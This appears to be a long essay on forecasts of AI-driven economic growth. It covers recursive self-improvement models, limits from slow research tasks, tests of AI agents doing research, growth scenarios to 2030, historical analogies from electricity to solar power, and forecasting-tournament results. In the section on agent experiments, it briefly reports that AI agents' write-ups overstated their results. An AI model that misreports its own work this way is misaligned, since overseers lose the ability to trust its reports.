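Before 1880, more output led to more children, and so to more researchers. AI could restore this loop even if population no longer grows with output. If AI systems can do research and produce goods as well as people can, people could spend extra output on more AI researchers. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". He thinks stagnation is plausible too, since a shrinking supply of new researchers would slow growth if AI doesn't replace them. The economists in a survey he cites were much more conservative, and all thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow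 by less than 5% a year on average through 2100. But they saw growth data only for the twentieth century and weren't asked about advanced AI.

The long-run models are based on very little data. They contain two transitions, or three if one follows Hanson in counting the evolution of larger animal brains as an earlier growth mode. Hanson's hunting era is based only on two population estimates, ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE, plus whichever estimate one accepts for the eve of farming. The early output figures are mostly calculated from population. In *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data for these eras "pretty poor".

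Ben Garfinkel's post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* challenges the idea of smooth acceleration, partly because radiocarbon evidence suggests that farming brought separate surges in separate regions. In the discussion, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate. He also found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past.

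Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, replies that even if history is a series of separate growth modes, another jump could still follow. He adds that the theoretical case for AI-driven growth doesn't depend on ancient data, though it would be somewhat weaker without them. That seems about right. The long record is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 2% a year, but it is a poor basis for predicting when growth will speed up or how quickly the economy will then double. Those predictions require looking at how research works.

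### The research equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation. Leaving out a constant, it can be written as

g = R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, and R is research effort. For AI, A is software efficiency, which rises as it takes less computing to train a model of a given ability. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, a field that has doubled its level of technology needs twice as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

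Now suppose AI does all the research. If doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same computers do twice as much research, R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

g = A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next one. If λ is smaller, progress slows, even though human researchers are not holding it back. The next table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

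| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | Growth | Second doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accelerates | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | Steady | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | Fades | 17 months | 75 years |

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The bottom row shows why Cunningham and colleagues disagree. Feedback loops are also not new in themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long run better tools for designing chips. β can also change over time. It would presumably rise as software approached its physical limits, so even a real acceleration would end.

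Cunningham and colleagues have made a first attempt to measure this feedback loop. Using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups engineers report that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with about four times at 15%.

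By this estimate, AI does not yet speed up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. The estimate is rough because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. The gain per point has also been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that AI could cross the threshold soon.

AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or helping the economy make more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each of these feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a loop in which higher economic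 output pays for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, which is the step most in doubt.

### The work that stays slow

The usual reply to such models is that some part of research will stay slow. Suppose a share u of the work can't be sped up and AI makes the rest k times as fast. The overall speed-up is

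1 / (u + (1 − u) / k)

If 20% of the work stays at its original speed and the rest becomes ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. It cannot exceed 5, however fast the rest becomes.

| Share of work that can't be sped up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

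Making the automated work another ten times faster helps much less than shrinking the slow share from 20% to 5%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its model on a similar distinction, between the share of research tasks AI can do and how much research it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. Many models treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is implausible according to the paper, and I think most people who have worked in research would agree. If a system can't choose good research problems, running a million copies of it may only produce more work on bad ones.

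Several things could make up the slow share. People may still have to decide what is worth trying. Experiments need computing power, and a training run can occupy a data centre for a month, whether a person or an AI planned it. Data may run short. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in AI software has depended on ever more computing power, whose growth could run into limits on electricity or capital. Much depends on how far cleverer researchers could make up for fewer experiments, and economists disagree about that.

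People who expect rapid acceleration accept the arithmetic but deny that the slow share of the work is fixed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. In the table, this means moving down the rows as well as across. For example, an AI system that takes over experiments this year might take over some of the planning next year.

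Even with a permanent ceiling on the speedup, AI progress would still be fast by the standards of governments. At 3.6 times the old speed, ten years of progress would take less than three. A 20% bottleneck is therefore a good argument against a growth explosion, but it gives little reason to expect enough time to adapt.

### What agents can do so far

AI developers publish some evidence about their own research. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a document that describes a model and its tests, doesn't mention this contribution.

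Saving weeks on one job doesn't show how much faster research goes as a whole. Suppose agents could do half of all research work instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go only twice as fast. Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and probably keep many of the hardest.

Outside researchers have tested AI on larger pieces of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their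 write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a more open task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 of AI use, and asked the original authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

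The failures had little to do with programming. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats to weak findings. They stopped with more than half the money unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, went much the same way.

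Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose normal-technology view predicts slow change, both co-wrote the study. Still, the graders knew the most about each question, and the weaknesses they described were basic. Blind review avoids some of these biases, but it lets a developer submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

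Agents do far better when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results. Eight hours is very little time for research, but the agents were clearly useful.

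Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, the open-ended part of AI research becomes the u in the bottleneck formula, and the speed-up depends on its share of the work. Nobody has measured that share well. It also changes as models improve, and stronger models overtook the ones used in the rejected-papers study within months. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models. A few accepted papers would be better evidence about self-improvement than another record on a coding test.

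### Three scenarios for growth

Faster AI research would affect most people only through what the resulting systems do outside AI research. In September 2026, economists at Anthropic and their co-authors published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the economy up to 2030. They describe three scenarios, attach no probabilities to them and say the scenarios are not predictions. The next table combines their GDP figures with the shares of work given in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

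| Scenario | Yearly growth by 2030 | Doubling time at that rate | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Share of all tasks using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 29 years | 1.6% higher | 4% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 13 years | 8.3% higher | 12% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 5 years | 32% higher | Nearly a third |

In the modest scenario, AI's effects resemble those of the computer or the internet. The extreme scenario would be a new growth mode by the standards of the past century, though its doubling time is far longer than Hanson's two weeks and its growth rate is half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. In that scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12%, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, and the median answers were close to the substantial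 scenario.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. In its model, however, the new ideas from faster research raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, and nearly all the growth comes from AI taking over existing work. Research in the model still depends on physical tasks, and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound.

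Korinek also co-wrote the paper whose simulation reaches infinite growth in six years. The two papers make different assumptions about which feedback loops exist, so they don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only one could get a very wrong idea of what economists have established.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that forecasting models of this kind estimate how much AI could produce but neglect what people would want from it. In her view, economic value comes from meeting human needs, and once a technology meets a need cheaply, people spend more of their money on something else. The work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from about three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2%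 of British GDP. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, and growth to come instead from trust, relationships and things made by hand.

Her argument works like the bottleneck formula applied to a whole economy. If AI makes most goods nearly free, the things it can't provide take up most of people's spending and hold down overall growth. That is a strong reason to doubt that 15% growth could last for decades, but a weaker reason to rule out a few years of it, since electricity became a small part of the economy only after it had transformed factories and homes.

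Coyle's objection is also weaker against forecasts of AI's capabilities than against forecasts of GDP. A developer whose agents speed up its research could build far more capable systems while national growth stays at 2.4%, because it can use its own AI without any change in what the public buys. But it still needs money for chips and electricity, and investors will eventually stop funding the experiments if customers don't want enough of what AI produces.

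## How comparisons have fared with earlier new technologies

Forecasters have often judged new technologies by older ones, and enough time has passed to check some of those forecasts. In four of the five cases below, people expected the technology to follow a familiar pattern, but some people expected self-driving cars to break sharply with the past.

### Computers as the new electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David answered with the history of electricity, which American factories had used for a generation before their productivity rose much. In *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, Pethokoukis (2023) quotes David's most exact statement of the parallel. David wrote in 1990 that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's lamp and first power stations as his own readers were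 from Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor.

David's *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), an early version of his paper comparing computers with the dynamo, advised economists to take a long view but gave no dated forecast. It stressed that the course of a technological transition depends on chance and on earlier choices. Later readers turned the advice into a prediction. For example, the headline of History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* adds that the same "will prove true of information technology".

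Taken literally, the parallel between electrification and computers would have predicted the computer productivity surge more than a decade too late. Productivity in American factories surged from 1919 to 1929, 38 to 48 years after 1881, David's date for the first power stations. Counting from the microprocessor in 1970, the same lag puts the computer surge between 2008 and 2018. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s, by about 3% a year from 1995, and by about 1.5% again after 2005, so the surge had faded before 2008.

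David was right that a delay needn't mean failure, and Pethokoukis says the boom of the 1990s made him look prescient. But computing power became cheaper much faster than electricity ever had, and the internet gave firms a new use for machines they already owned. The history of electricity would therefore have helped a forecaster explain the delay but not predict when it would end.

The delay may also have been smaller than economists thought. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts compares how much steam, electricity and computing each added to growth. He finds that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995, and suggests that the puzzle is why economists had expected more from it sooner. A forecast that productivity will rise eventually is very hard to refute, so its success here deserves only modest credit.

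### Atomic energy and the bomb

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford spoke to the British Association about changing one element into another by firing particles at its atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, records a warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable report printed in the *Otago Daily Times* two days after the speech, also includes the word "moonshine", so the remark was not invented later. Its exact wording is uncertain. One version limits it to the means and knowledge of the time, which would make it a fair description of 1933 and hardly a forecast.

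Rutherford had good evidence, because in every experiment until then physicists had needed to fire a new particle from outside for each reaction, and most of the particles missed. The physicist Leo Szilard recalls in *England 1933* that he was walking through London, thinking about Rutherford's statement, when he realised that a reaction could keep itself going if it released particles that set off further reactions.

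Let k be the average number of new reactions that each reaction sets off. A single reaction then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Let k be the average number of further reactions that each nuclear reaction triggers. If k is 0.9, a single reaction leads to an average total of ten, counting the first, and the process dies out. If k is 2, the total after 80 rounds is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In the experiments Rutherford reviewed, k was effectively zero, so repeating them would never have shown what happens when k is above one.

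Szilard didn't yet know of an element that would do this, and chemists in Berlin didn't discover that uranium splits until the end of 1938. It was reasonable to doubt him in 1933, but less reasonable to treat failures with one process as evidence about another that nobody had tried.

After Hiroshima, some people thought of the atomic bomb as a larger conventional weapon. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, estimated that 220 bombers carrying conventional bombs could have done the same damage to the city. This was a sensible account of what had happened. A 2015 study by the research group AI Impacts finds that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per unit of weight, but were not clearly cheaper than other explosives for the same effect.

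The comparison of nuclear attacks to bigger air raids failed as a forecast within about twelve years. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb some 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The intercontinental missile then cut the shortest time for an attack between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, by the figures in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Anyone planning for bigger air raids would have assumed that defenders could shoot down some of the bombers and that a country could recover between attacks.

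### Reactors, solar panels and self-driving cars

American utilities that ordered nuclear reactors in the 1960s expected them to become cheaper as builders gained experience and made them larger, as coal-fired plants had. Early prices seemed to confirm this because manufacturers had sold several plants at fixed prices and at a loss. The Congressional Budget Office later found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the utilities' estimates, even before interest.

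Nuclear plants broke the pattern because of how companies built them. Workers assembled each huge plant on site, often to a new design, and regulators tightened safety rules during construction. South Korea repeated standard designs and reported falling costs, so rising costs weren't inherent to nuclear power.

Solar power grew faster than forecasters expected. According to the energy historian Vaclav Smil, coal took about sixty years, from 1840 to 1900, to go from 5% of the world's energy to half. On that precedent, solar power would take generations to make a similar rise. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly installations of solar panels staying roughly level, but installations kept rising. The agency says its scenarios aren't forecasts, but many people used them as forecasts. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from about 1% in 2015 to about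 7% in 2024.

Factories make solar panels by the million, and the price has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. After d doublings, the price is

starting price × 0.8^d

Ten doublings of cumulative solar panel production cut the price by 89%. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, whose orders bring the next doubling sooner. Coal had no comparable process, since mines get deeper as people dig. Smil's precedent was a poor guide to how fast people would install panels. It was a better guide to how long a whole energy system takes to change, because solar still supplies only a small share of all energy, including fuel for heating, transport and industry.

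The most important difference between reactors and solar panels was that reactors are building projects and panels are factory products. Someone who classed both simply as new ways to make electricity would have missed it. But solar isn't a safe precedent for every clean technology either. In 2022, two groups of forecasters gave median predictions of 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes.

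The people who dismissed precedent were wrong about self-driving cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020 and began a small service in Austin only in 2025, with staff in the cars. Waymo, which has the same owner as Google, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week, but only in a handful of American cities.

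Computer vision had improved very quickly, but a car also has to handle rare situations. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95% sure that its cars do no worse, a company with no deaths so far would need n miles, where

(1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives n of about 300 million. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are more common. Even so, a car that drives well for a thousand miles has shown almost nothing about fatal accidents. This is the kind of limit on speed that the normal-technology view describes, and a forecaster who expected a slow, city-by-city rollout would have beaten Musk easily.

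### Feedback and falling costs

The comparisons that were too cautious involved technologies with feedback, in which each step makes the next one easier. Chain reactions and solar panels both have this feedback, and computing had a milder version, since better chips helped engineers design the next ones. Old technologies without it were therefore poor guides to how fast these would advance. With reactors, experience raised costs because it brought stricter rules and more complicated designs.

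The condition k > 1 plays the same role in a chain reaction as λ > β does in the previous section's model of self-improving AI. In both, the process fades below a threshold and grows above it. Even plentiful evidence from below the threshold can be a poor guide to what happens above it. This removes an argument against people who expect AI to speed up its own development, but they still have to show that AI research will cross the threshold, just as Szilard still had to find an element that could sustain a chain reaction.

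These explanations are also easier to give in hindsight. Solar prices had been falling since the 1970s, so an attentive forecaster could have used the trend, but most of the rules that made reactors expensive came after the first orders. Anyone can also pick five cases that support a lesson they already favour, so tests with a fixed procedure are more informative.

### Experiments with analogies

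Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested whether analogies improve forecasts of how conflicts end. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they asked experts to list past situations similar to the one they were given, rate how similar each was, and say which possible outcome each one matched. An administrator then used a rule to turn their answers into a forecast, so the experts couldn't adjust it to suit their instincts.

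Across eight conflicts, experts who used only their judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60%. Letting experts work together didn't make their forecasts more accurate.

Structured analogies thus cut the share of wrong forecasts by about a fifth, from 68% to 54%. The 60% figure needs more caution, because experts with first-hand knowledge of several similar cases may be better forecasters anyway. Nobody has first-hand experience of the Industrial Revolution, and it is only one case, while the best results were associated with two analogies. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about new technologies, because they concerned decisions by people in conflicts, and there are a great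 many past conflicts to draw on.

Experts' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study by the same pair in which experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they made with high confidence and 41% of the 35 they made with low confidence. With so few forecasts, that gap could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the confident experts knew more. According to the article, role-playing, in which people act out the parties to a conflict, reduced error by 47% in an earlier study, much more than the fifth for structured analogies. Role-playing involves reasoning about the case itself.

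A fixed procedure doesn't prevent people from choosing a comparison for its conclusion. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called "the global warming alarm movement". They searched the literature and asked experts with different views to nominate analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming", then screened the suggestions. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, finds the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed".

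The wording of the target can bias which past cases people choose. People usually call a warning an "alarm" when they think it was exaggerated. When a warning turns out to be right, as with the damage that aerosol gases did to the ozone layer, they are more likely to call it a discovery. Someone who asks for past alarms will therefore hear mostly about false ones, however fair the rest of the procedure is. Forecasters who compare worries about AI with "past technology panics" have the same problem, while those who compare AI only with invasions and extinctions favor cases that ended badly.

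### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts instead measured trends to learn how often a technology leaps far ahead of its past rate of progress, since such a leap in AI would leave little time to prepare. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden change, many from the public, then studied 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of explosives (AI Impacts, 2019). For each new record, they calculated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level.

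Researchers who examined 38 historical trends found ten events that moved a measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The large jumps include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables under the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large jump.

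That 32% is a loose upper limit, since people suggested these trends because they looked sudden. A separate and much quicker count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, finds "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that perhaps four of the 12, or 8% of all 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

Large jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, so a single trend has about a 3% chance of a large jump over thirty years. Someone who follows twenty unrelated trends for that long has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰). Researchers measure AI in far more than twenty ways, so a jump on one benchmark would be much less remarkable than a jump on a measure chosen beforehand. Grace also reports that particular features of products, such as the size of ships, jumped much more often than other measures, averaging 4.6 jumps per trend compared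 with 0.7.

Some jumps hardly mattered, such as the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years. The printing press mattered a great deal but involved no clear jump. After it arrived, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the number of books didn't rise far above its uneven earlier trend. Sharp changes in the rate of growth appeared in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump of some size. A lack of past jumps in a technology is therefore only weak evidence that its progress won't speed up.

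A few jumps were predictable. Early aeroplanes were roughly as fast as the best ocean liners but lacked the range to cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved year by year without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. When they could make the trip, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Someone tracking the progress of aeroplanes could have forecast this jump, even though the crossing record showed no sign of it. AI agents might replace workers in a similar way if they improve steadily at a job but employers can't rely on them until errors fall below some level. Adoption would then stay flat for years before rising steeply, and the earlier adoption figures would give little warning.

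Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. Grace notes that they relied on a newly discovered source of energy, needed a minimum amount of material to work, and received about $23 billion of investment in 2018 prices. One participant in the discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the suddenness of the advance owed less to the physics, and more to the huge effort to produce uranium and plutonium, than people think. Another replies that this amounts to choosing a time window and a measure to fit a story. The disagreement matters for AI because governments can see a vast industrial effort being built up but may get no warning of a new physical effect.

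AI Impacts looked at only two trends in AI, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012. Neither had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Two trends are too few to give a base rate, and both end before the systems people now worry about.

### What forecasters expected of AI

Direct forecasts of AI offer a more relevant test. The 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked about near-term milestones as well as human extinction. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances that they had assigned to what then happened:

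| What happened | Experienced forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the experienced forecasters, whom the institute calls superforecasters, underestimated it more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent evidence for the experts' view, because the same advance in language models led to all of them. If they are counted as a single result, they favour that view by closer to 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were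 independent.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that the institute could score by then, which also covered energy and weapons. Individual forecasters did no better than either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast of all participants did somewhat better than predicting no change, but no better than extending the trend.

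Predicting no change works well across many questions because most things change slowly and most feared events don't occur in a given year. It fails on the few questions where change is accelerating. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast of no change will be 50% too low after one year. A forecast that repeats last year's increase every year will be 25% too low after one year and 69% too low after three. A method can therefore have an excellent average record and still fail on fast-moving AI, where governments most need it to work.

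Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, quotes a team of XPT participants that traced its main disagreement to whether members projected from very recent trends or took "the long view". Those who took the long view pointed out that AI was about 75 years old as an idea and that many hopeful predictions had failed. Experienced forecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour test of imitating a human, while the experts' median was 2046.

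The long view was a proper use of a reference class, and it would have given good forecasts for most of those 75 years. Its weakness was that it gave every year equal weight. Davidson's method for estimating when AGI will arrive, described earlier, is meant to correct this.

People who follow recent trends have a better record on benchmarks, but not on everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very capable AI soon. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on a test of difficult mathematics (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%), too high on a test of software repair (88%, 80.9%) and too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62%, 82%).

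The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory than about benchmark scores. They expected three leading developers to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Revenue and public worry had much shorter records to extrapolate from than benchmarks did. Accurate forecasts of test scores are therefore limited evidence that someone can forecast AI's effects on society.

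Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the experts expected by December came before the survey closed.

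The panel has also come to expect larger effects. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will be on the scale of electricity, 24% that it will be on the scale of agriculture, and 11% that it will match the rise of humans. Nine months earlier, the largest group of experienced forecasters had thought AI most likely to be a technology of the decade, like the credit card. This time the largest group chose electricity. The comparison with electricity had become the middle position, with experts giving the two higher levels a combined 35% chance as well.

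None of this shows who is right about catastrophe. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risk. Their answers about the distant future were also inconsistent. After the tournament, the experienced forecasters' median estimate of the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2070.

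Mistakes about timing still affect estimates of risk. In a companion post, Hadshar reports that experienced forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, so that scenario contributed about 0.13 percentage points to the total. In the 2026 survey, the median experienced forecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2047 as the median date if they do. That implies a chance of about 40% by 2047. The definitions differ and medians don't combine exactly, but if the chance of AGI were 40% and the risk given AGI were still 1%, the scenario would contribute about 0.4 percentage points, three times as much.
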